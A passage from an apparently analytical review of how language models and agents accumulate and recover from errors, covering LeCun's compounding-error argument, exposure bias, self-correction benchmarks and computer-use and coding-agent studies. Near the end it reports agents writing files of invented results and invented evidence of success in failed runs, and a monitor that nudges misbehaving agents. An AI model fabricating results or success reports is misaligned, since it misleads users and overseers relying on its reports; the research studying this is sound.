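The comparison does not show that changing its answer made the model more accurate, because the questions that led to a change may have differed from the others. In an experiment that altered the questions but not the activations, Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, and the model settled on an answer sooner. The length of the process therefore depends on the options, but the experiment doesn't show whether an error signal caused the switches. A quick association with "fish" could dominate the early passes and a slower computation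 could overtake it later, without anything in the model detecting that "fish" was wrong. To distinguish these two explanations, an experimenter could strengthen a wrong option after it had taken the lead, see whether the model returned to the right one, and then look for activations whose removal prevented the return.

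## Whether errors accumulate, and how recovery is learned

If a model gets a small share of its steps wrong and can never repair a mistake, it will almost certainly fail at a long enough task. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this the basis of a well-known case against autoregressive language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, lets $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability

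$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^T.$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated at a seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### What the argument assumes

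Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. In an interview, LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Independence is the least important of the three. Let $e_t$ be the probability that step $t$ is wrong given that every earlier step was right. The probability of completing $T$ steps without a mistake is the product of the terms $(1 - e_t)$, whether or not the errors are independent. This product falls at least exponentially with $T$ if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, but only as a power of $T$ if $e_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

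In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, about 9% in one study of natural text, depend on distant context, and that the error rate on the rest approaches zero. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 have a 1% chance of error, the whole text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 do. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower-than-exponential decline only by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and they have not fitted their model to data.

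The argument works only if errors are both as common as visible slips and impossible to repair. Whether they are depends on what counts as an error. If a token is an error only when no continuation could still lead to a correct answer, errors are irreparable by definition. But they may then be very rare, because a model can often write "that was wrong" and redo the step. If any visible slip counts as an error, errors are common enough to measure, but many can be repaired.

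A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a similar point about step-by-step reasoning. A model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so its chance of being wrong rises and then falls. The formula does not allow this. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also excludes it, because it measures the distance between an output and a reference and assumes that adding tokens never brings the two closer. That assumption suits a score like gSCAN's exact match, where a wrong turn stays in the sequence, but not an agent that has to reach a red circle, since a later step can undo the harm.

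The section on hitting times describes a walker on a line of cells. If it steps towards the goal 95% of the time, its chance of covering 100 cells without a wrong step is about 0.6%. It still always reaches the goal eventually, because later steps can undo wrong ones, and it takes only 111 steps on average.

### A chain that allows recovery

The simplest way to include repair is a chain with two states, on track and off track. An agent that is on track leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $a_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

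$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t).$$

For an agent that starts on track, the solution is

$$a_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t.$$

The second term decays to zero, leaving a long-run share of $r/(e+r)$. Without recovery, $r = 0$ and the formula reduces to LeCun's. The table uses an error rate of 5%.

| Recovery rate $r$ | On track after 50 steps | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
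| 0 | 7.7% | practically 0% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |

With any chance of recovery, the success rate eventually stops depending on the length of the task. Miranda proposes testing whether this chain fits success rates better than $(1-e)^T$ when a program checks each step of a model's work, but the post reports no results.

The chain overestimates success on tasks where some mistakes are final, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. Suppose an agent with $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$ also has a 1% chance, at each step it spends off track, of losing the task for good. The share of runs not yet lost then decays exponentially again, but it halves only about every 775 steps. If the agent could never recover, half of all runs would be off track for good after 13 or 14 steps. LeCun's formula therefore has the right form for such tasks if $e$ is the rate of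 fatal mistakes, which depends as much on how quickly the agent recovers as on how often it errs.

### Exposure bias and unfamiliar states

The chain also treats $e$ and $r$ as constants, but training may make both worse once the agent has erred. This is the concern about exposure bias, the mismatch described in the opening section.

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, puts bounds on the damage. Its simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to choose the expert's action in each state that the expert visited. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular measure of error. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per step on the expert's states. Over $T$ steps of acting for itself, its total excess error $R$ satisfies

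$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon.$$

The lower bound describes an agent that makes mistakes no more often after a first mistake than before it. At the upper bound, one mistake leaves the agent in states so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then results in $T$ errors, one at step 2 results in $T - 1$, and so on. Each of these cases has a probability of about $\epsilon$, so the expected total is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that is about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 at the lower bound.

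Training the agent on its own mistakes removes the square from the bound. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the agent acts for itself, an expert labels each state the agent reaches with the right action, and the agent trains again on all the data so far. Now $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the agent itself visits, so the expected number of errors in $T$ steps is $T\epsilon$. If the expert can recover from any single error in at most $u$ extra steps, errors add at most about $uT\epsilon$ steps in total. On the open grid $u$ is 2, while in Sokoban one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The linear bound is therefore useful only where recovery is possible and takes reasonably few steps.

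The taxi model trained on shortest paths, which failed after almost every forced detour, comes close to the worst case. Behaviour cloning is much less risky when mistakes lead to states that the expert visits anyway. This probably explains why the network in Recursive Decoding often recovered, although it too was trained only on correct routes.

### Early measurements in generated text

Researchers first tried to measure exposure bias in language models that continue a passage of text, and reached opposite conclusions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a real passage or one it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the model should do better after the real passage, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

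The advantage was very small and did not grow. Real passages of 20 to 60 words improved the continuation's automatic scores for quality and diversity by about 1% at most. Human raters scored the continuations from 0 to 5, first for quality without seeing the preceding passage, and then for how well they fitted it. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points, or about 3%, for fit.

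He and colleagues also damaged the real passages by shuffling their words. Intact passages had an advantage over shuffled ones of 6% for passages of 20 words and 10% for passages of 60. The effect faded as the model kept writing, which they called self-recovery.

After a passage of random words, the model recovered its fluency but not the topic. It wrote grammatical English about "New Canterbury City" and a politician's death, although the article was about an air force officer. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a model that ignored the earlier text completely would show no exposure bias on their measures, yet it would be useless for any task with a goal. Self-recovery in this sense is closer to returning to a default state than to finding a way to a goal.

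Arora and colleagues measured error accumulation directly by having GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert and compared the two models' probabilities for each token. Total error grew faster than length, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. How far the error exceeded the lower bound $T\epsilon$ depended on how they chose the tokens.

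| How the next token was chosen | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Drawn from the model's own probabilities | 39% |
| Drawn with extra randomness | 25% |

When the model always chose the most probable token, one continuation kept repeating a sentence about a broken blockade. All the rows come from the same trained model, so its error on real text can't explain the differences between them. A little randomness in choosing tokens may keep one mistake from leading to a loop.

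The two results conflict less than they seem to. Even an excess of 70% is tiny compared with the upper bound, which would multiply the errors several hundredfold over a text of this length. Arora and colleagues also followed the text for much longer, and the excess should grow with length. But their expert is only an approximation, and it may be inaccurate when GPT-2's text becomes strange. He and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by training a small model on text from a larger one, whose probabilities they knew. The difference in that experiment was between 0.1% and 2.7%, again with no upward trend. Both studies used models that are now very old. They suggest that errors did accumulate, but usually only mildly, and that the accumulation was worst in text that had begun to repeat itself.

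### Errors in longer tasks

Later experiments use tasks in which a program can check each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models look up numbers and add them to a running total over many turns, a task that requires no planning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it also occurred in larger models.

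Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption because one error makes the next more likely. This leads to collapse only if the effect is strong enough. Suppose a model errs on 2% of turns when its record is clean, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds half a point to its error rate. The error rate then settles at 4%. If each point added a full point instead, the error rate would keep rising.

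Writing out their reasoning before each answer seems to stop models from self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when the same models used their thinking mode. The task also matters. In that study's own experiments, a model that wrote down a counter and added one at each step kept count where the running total had failed. The study also describes work by Pai and Xian in which models making 196 tool calls, each depending on the last, lost track of a round number they had to infer. An agent that writes its state down and reads it back has something closer to a closed loop.

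Most of the evidence on realistic work comes from success rates on whole tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR measured a model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon doubled about every 207 days. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord observed that the data would be explained well by a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of fatal failure per minute of human work. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and each doubling of the horizon means the hazard has halved.

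If the hazard were constant, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50% success. METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Later analyses therefore concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and Ord agreed in 2026 that it probably isn't constant. A falling hazard might mean that agents recover better once they are well into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step of a hard task and a 1% chance at each step of an easy one, and half the tasks at every length are hard. The risk per step never changes within a task, but the average risk appears to fall from 5.5% at the first step to 1.6% per step between steps 20 and 40, because nearly all the tasks the agent completes at those lengths are easy.

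Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long, so the horizon at which four runs all succeed should be a quarter of the horizon for one run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means the hazard rises during a task.

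That conclusion also depends on the first steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each time, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Those steps come before the extra ones, so errors in the extra steps cannot have caused the difference. The longer lists in the prompt seem to account for the largest part of it. Some of the decline in success on long tasks is therefore present from the start, and METR's curves cannot show how much of the rest comes from accumulated mistakes.

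Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. This looks more like one early mistake left unrepaired than a steady build-up of small ones. The sample can't be used to estimate the recovery rate $r$, though, because it contains only failures, and a run that recovered completely would have succeeded.

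### Teaching a model to recover

Most methods for teaching recovery put mistakes into the training data. The imitation-learning bounds suggest that this should help because it trains the model on states that never appear in correct examples.

One approach is to train models on records of searches. In Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, a record might show a solver combining two numbers, finding that the result doesn't lead to a solution, and going back to combine two others. Feng and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. Gandhi and colleagues trained models on complete searches, including the mistakes and backtracking, while Lehnert and colleagues trained theirs to imitate A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A model that learns from these records can search within its own output, where failed branches are a normal part of reaching an answer.

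Another approach adds a correction directly after each mistake. Ye and colleagues (2024) inserted wrong steps into solutions of artificial school maths problems, each followed by a retraction marker and the right step. Models trained on these solutions solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. For planning tasks, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on wrong actions followed by corrections. According to Feng and colleagues, these models recognised their mistakes, but correcting them did not make their plans valid more often.

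The two-state chain offers one possible explanation for this disappointing result. The long-run share of time on track is $r/(e+r)$, so it stays the same if training on mistakes doubles the recovery rate $r$ but also teaches the model to make mistakes at twice the rate $e$. The replacement action may also be no better than the original, since the same network chooses both.

Feng and colleagues leave the mistakes out of the training loss, so training on their abort token doesn't teach the model to make them. Self-Backtracking, a related method by Yang and colleagues (2026), teaches the model to produce a token that sends it back to an earlier state to search again. Its training examples also reward the model for reproducing the correct steps before the token. When Feng and colleagues compared the two training objectives on Countdown, training on the abort token alone worked better, whether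 the program then restarted or went back. Labels for the abort token are also easier to produce, because a program can label a move as illegal by checking only that move, but may have to search every continuation to label a position as hopeless.

All these methods have a weakness if somebody else chooses the mistakes, because a model may find its own errors harder to notice than planted ones, as in the experiments by Phan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model generates its own attempts, so it practises only on mistakes it actually makes. It receives a reward when the result is right. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that its model R1-Zero began to re-examine earlier steps during such training without being given worked examples of doing so. However, a reward at the end does not identify the step that went wrong, and a model that never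 succeeds has nothing to learn from. Search traces or corrected mistakes can help by making the first successes more likely.

### A habit of correcting, or steering by the goal

A model trained on corrections may learn only that corrections are common. If half the steps in its training data come with a retraction, it can imitate the data by retracting often, whether or not the last step was wrong. Counting how many mistakes it corrects would not reveal this. For example, if an agent errs on 5% of its steps, and retracts half of its wrong steps and a tenth of its right ones, it will undo nearly four right steps for every wrong one.

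A suitable null model would retract steps at random, as often as the trained model does. If the trained model's retractions depend on the goal, it should retract wrong steps much more often than right ones. A habit of retracting certain kinds of step could produce the same difference. The goal can therefore be moved, as in the earlier tests, so that a step the model usually retracts becomes a good one. A model with only the habit would still retract it.

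*The Regretful Agent* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a navigation agent whose corrections are tied to its goal. The agent follows written directions through photographs of real places, and one part of its network estimates how much of the route it has completed. If the estimate drops after a step, the agent becomes more likely to go back to the previous location. It also stores the estimate for every place it has visited and gives unvisited places the maximum value of 1, so after turning back it tends to try somewhere new. In one example, the agent turned away from two places it had already seen and took an unvisited direction, after which its estimated progress rose from 0.29 to 0.52. The method raised the success rate by five percentage points over the best earlier agents that also committed to one move at a time.

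Here the agent corrects its route based on its estimated progress towards the described destination, so changing the directions should change which steps it reverses. If the right route first leads through a corridor that looks unpromising, the estimate can be wrong and the agent may turn back from a correct step. The designers also had to stop it from moving back and forth between two places.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee steering either. It can reward a habit, such as the maze network's preference for one corner, unless the goal varies enough during training that the habit doesn't help.

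A model can also learn to recover without explicit training in correction. The Manhattan model was trained on random walks in which no moves were marked as mistakes, but by learning to predict those walks it developed the goal compass, which it could use after a forced detour.

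## Recovery in language-model reasoning and computer use

After a forced detour, the Manhattan model could drive on from wherever it was without undoing anything. On a computer, a wrong step may, for example, overwrite a file or change a setting, and an agent may have to restore the earlier state before it can finish the task properly. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents that use a mouse and keyboard can do this.

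### Undoing a mistake on a desktop

The tasks came from OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two benchmarks in which an agent uses ordinary applications on a Linux or Windows machine and a program checks the result. Bang and colleagues first collected each agent's successful runs and kept those whose recorded actions worked again three times in a row when replayed. They then replayed a run up to an intermediate point, the target state, and told the same model to go off course. This usually lasted one step in the short version of the test and up to five in the long version. The agent then had a limited number of steps to act from the resulting error state.

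To check whether the agent had restored the target state, a program replayed the rest of the original recording from wherever the agent ended up. The agent passed only if its screen closely matched the target screenshot before the replay and the replayed actions then completed the task. The replay can reveal differences that a screenshot would miss, such as an altered configuration file.

In the spontaneous condition, the agents kept their usual instructions and the record of their actions so far. They restored the target state in these shares of OSWorld tests:

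| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (computer use) | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, averaged under 1% in the main experiments. Even the two strongest agents rarely restored the earlier state, though both are several versions behind the models that now lead on ARC-AGI-3.

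Bang and colleagues conclude from the falling rates that extra steps don't help. I think the scoring probably explains much of the fall. Nobody told the agents to stop at the target state, so an agent that immediately undid its mistake and went on with the task would be well past that state after ten steps and fail the test.

The test measures whether an agent can restore an earlier state, but an agent can also recover by going forward. If it has typed the wrong number into a spreadsheet cell, it can finish the row and correct the cell later without returning to the earlier state. Bang and colleagues don't report how often the agents finished the task from these error states by any route, so we can infer little from the low figures about recovery that doesn't require restoration. Restoration still matters when a side effect outlasts the task. In their example, an agent tidies a folder as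 instructed but silently overwrites files that the user wanted to keep.

### When researchers ask for restoration

In another condition, the researchers told the agents to return to the target state and showed them a screenshot of it. Success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks, so the agents could often restore a state that they would not have restored unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. Even with the instruction, EvoCUA-32B recovered from at most 4.4% of short errors on OSWorld in four tests with different sampling settings.

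Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward weakens an agent's ability to go back. This would fit the Manhattan results, where the models trained on shortest paths coped worst with detours. But the study tested only two specialised agents, and one of them, EvoCUA-32B, did better on Windows, where it undid 14% to 20% of short errors.

The researchers don't compare any agent with one that acts at random. Random clicks would very rarely restore a desktop, so that null model would be easy to beat. A more demanding one would be an agent that pressed "undo" or "escape" whatever the error. It might restore the earlier state fairly often when the mistake was a single action. An agent that did nothing should score close to zero, because the researchers removed cases in which the error state looked almost the same as the target.

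Restoration had little effect on how many tasks the agents finished. In these runs, a second language model checked for errors and chose the point to return to. The agent then had up to ten extra steps to reach that point, after which the software removed the mistake from the agent's history.

| Agent | Tasks completed without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
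| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The clearest gain came from a separate comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, where the best of four variants raised success from 39.4% to 44.3% over three runs. Restoration may not explain the whole gain, because the second model's error detection and the extra steps could also have helped. Removing the mistake from the history could have helped too, since errors in a model's record can make further errors more likely. A useful control would interrupt the agent at random moments and give it the same extra steps.

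Incomplete restoration caused new mistakes. One agent scrolled down to find a font in a menu that was now covered by a terminal window. Like the Manhattan model when it lost track of its position, the agent was pursuing the right goal but had misjudged its current state.

### Systematic search and wandering

In written reasoning, a wrong step usually wastes only some tokens, and the model can return to an earlier idea by writing it down again. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, asked whether models explore problems systematically. They call an exploration systematic if it is valid, effective and necessary. It is valid if every step obeys the problem's rules, and effective if it reaches at least one goal. It is necessary if cutting any part would break the path or lose either a goal or a dead end that the search had ruled out.

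Any exploration that breaks one of these conditions counts as wandering, so the category is very broad. It would include the agent that walked two cells west before turning back towards the red circle, because we could cut the detour from its route. An agent can therefore wander in this sense while still steering strongly towards the goal.

Lu and colleagues use a branching tree to show why wandering may go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a search has to make $d$ two-way decisions to reach any of $m$ targets, and the model keeps the necessary branch open with probability $q$ at each decision. They give its chance of finding a target as

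$$1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten targets, the formula gives 99% at a depth of 10, 38% at 30 and 6% at 50. It assumes the targets are independent, but in a real tree a model that skips a branch loses every target on it, so its chances are lower.

Six models were tested on listing all the distinct orderings of a list with repeated items. The list 1, 1, 2, for example, has three (112, 121 and 211). Coverage, the share of valid orderings a model found, declined for every model as the number of orderings grew, and faster for the smaller models. The open models could write at most 32,768 tokens, and a list of eight different items has 40,320 orderings, so their coverage must eventually fall even if the search is perfectly systematic.

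A random baseline would make the coverage figures easier to interpret. A program that draws $N$ times at random from $N$ orderings, allowing repeats, finds about 63% of them. With $3N$ draws it finds about 95%. A model with 60% coverage may be generating orderings at random, or it may be working through them in order and stopping early. Counting the repeats would distinguish these cases. Lu and colleagues found repetition in another task, combining four numbers to make 24. One model kept returning to $12 + 13 - 8 + 2$, which is 19, and another repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

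The strongest models in that study, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now very old. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 newer reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 competition maths problems. It distinguishes isolated repairs from bursts, in which the model revises its work several times in quick succession. Wrong traces contained more revisions and more late bursts than correct ones, and the same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. Difficult problems may produce both revisions and wrong answers, so the fairest comparison is between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Still, the result is a good reason not to count every revision as a recovery.

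### Correcting one's own errors and other people's

Models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes in one or the other. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2. When the same sentence stood at the end of the model's own answer, the model simply stopped. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of correct final answers in the two conditions, Tsui defines the blind spot as

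$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, but was small or negative in reasoning models. Training data seem to explain much of the difference. Most examples in ordinary instruction datasets contain no words like "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning traces contains between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

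The label causally affects the model's behaviour. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations for its own errors and for a user's errors, then subtracted this average difference from the model's activations while it processed an error of its own. Two small models then corrected themselves more often, and an average difference computed from one set of problems also increased self-correction on other sets.

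*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model accepted a false claim in its own reasoning in 83% of cases, but in at most 3% when the claim appeared as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. There were only 30 cases per condition, but the difference is far too large to be chance. When the researchers told a model to audit its reasoning, it tended to solve the problem again without identifying the false claim, which can still lead to the right answer.

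These experiments use planted errors. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Relabelling therefore helps much less with natural mistakes, as the results of Phan and colleagues would suggest. This is probably because the model often lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong.

### When "wait" changes the answer

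Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot Tsui measured by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above its 84% with reasoning on. The word may work partly by stopping the model from ending its answer. A full test would also add "Wait" after correct answers, because a model that revises its answers indiscriminately will change some of those too.

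Models that spontaneously write "wait" are often just checking an answer they already have. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of the word before and after the probability of the answer jumps. "Wait" typically introduces an alternative before the jump and a check or restatement after it. This timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the word caused the jump.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often further reasoning changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every candidate answer in them. More than 90% of the reflections between consecutive candidates left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

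The 2% figure makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives a better measure. By my calculation, the eight models corrected between 7% and 19% of their wrong first answers, net of the right answers they changed to wrong ones. The rate varied greatly between problem sets, as these figures for Qwen3-8B show.

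| Problem set | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

The 67% may be too high. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the extracted answers, so extraction errors alone could account for many of the 8% of first answers on MATH500 that counted as wrong.

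Training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy, but mainly by improving the first answer. Two small models scored 4.05 points higher when trained on traces with six candidate answers than on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning also improved the first answers of two other models, by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and later reflection added at most 0.3 points.

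The silent corrections described earlier also occur in Qwen3-4B. Phan and colleagues planted errors in one set of maths problems and found that the model openly corrected 82% of them. In a further 11% of cases, it gave the right answer but left the error in its reasoning.

### How retries can imitate recovery

An agent that keeps trying will often succeed eventually, even if it learns nothing from its failures. The formula for restarting after an abort, $1 - (1 - p)^K$, applies here too. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. If the first success comes on the tenth attempt, the record contains nine errors followed by a success, which looks like recovery. The small models that Kang and colleagues trained behaved somewhat like this. After a wrong candidate answer, their next one was right only about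 5% of the time. At that rate, ten more independent candidates would include a right answer about 40% of the time.

Retrying works this well only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a set of software tests. The formula also overestimates the success rate when tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the rest are impossible, the first attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the tasks, rather than the 65% given by the formula.

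The right null model is the same language model starting afresh on each attempt, with no record of its failures but with the same total number of tokens and the same program to recognise success. If an agent that keeps its history solves no more tasks than this, its apparent recoveries are no better than retries. A model that starts afresh has the same chance of solving a given task on every attempt, whereas an agent that learns from its errors should have a rising chance. The comparison should be made task by task, because easy tasks are solved first and the later attempts are on harder ones, which can hide the rise in an average over all tasks.

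A second null model keeps the history but replaces each error message with one from an unrelated task. If the agent fixes its errors as often as it does with the real messages, it isn't using them.

Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and gave it five more attempts at each, either from the beginning or from a point before its error. Starting partway through worked better, even from a randomly chosen earlier step, although the advantage shrank with more attempts. This differs from the Countdown puzzle, where keeping the good part of an attempt brought no benefit. But a program had restored the earlier state, so the experiment shows that a good starting point helps, not that the agent can return to one on its own.

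### Errors in long software tasks

Coding agents often make mistakes in runs that succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. This figure leaves out failed runs, so it is not a recovery rate. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

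An agent that waits for an error message will often react too late. In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. When one agent tried to enter a project's folder, the command failed without any message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error message 21 steps after the mistake.

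Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, so Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. However, blind retrying would produce the same pattern. If an agent has a 10% chance of fixing the problem at each step and gives up after 12 steps, its failures all last 12 steps and its successes have a median of 5. Its chance of fixing the problem is the same at step 12 as at step 1, so the two medians alone are no reason to stop early.

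Error messages appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agents responded to at least one message in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This gap looks like good evidence that feedback guides recovery, though some of it probably arises because the researchers counted responses in failed runs only if they came before the error became unrecoverable. Half of the decisive errors left the agent at most one step before that point.

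Recovery also depends on the quality of the feedback. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports that three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected 70.3% of 590 errors while turning visual designs into working code. They recovered from more than 85% of errors when a compiler or similar tool identified the problem, but from only 17% when the signal was an ambiguous configuration problem. Repetition may account for some of these recoveries, because failed tool calls made up 71% of the errors and included timeouts, which can disappear if the agent just tries again.

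An agent that understands its errors should retry after a temporary fault and stop after a permanent one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes tests in which two Qwen3 models lacked permission to access the data they needed. With an added software layer that changed how errors reached the agent, both models made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the layer, they made an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests, and wrote a file of invented results in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. Each model had only six tasks per condition, so the percentages are rough, but the design is a useful test of whether an agent understands its errors. Zhao and colleagues found invented evidence of success in 26% of their failed runs, so an agent's own report is not enough to establish that it recovered.

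An outside prompt can also trigger a recovery. In *Wink* (2026), an automatic system monitored coding agents for misbehaviour and nudged them to correct it. Agents recovered in about 90% of conversations with one nudge and about 80% of those with several. To know how many of these recoveries the nudges caused, we would need the recovery rate in similar conversations without nudges.

Newer agents still miss many defects when nothing draws attention to them. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 212 real code changes that had introduced a defect developers later fixed. The models fixed 91% of the defects when told about them. When given only the original task, they completed it and avoided the defect 20% of the time. This second test mostly measures foresight, but the researchers also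 asked some models to review and repair their finished work. For Claude Opus 5, the share of tasks completed without the defect rose from 24.5% to 35.8%. However, the share completed with or without the defect fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, so the review also broke working code.
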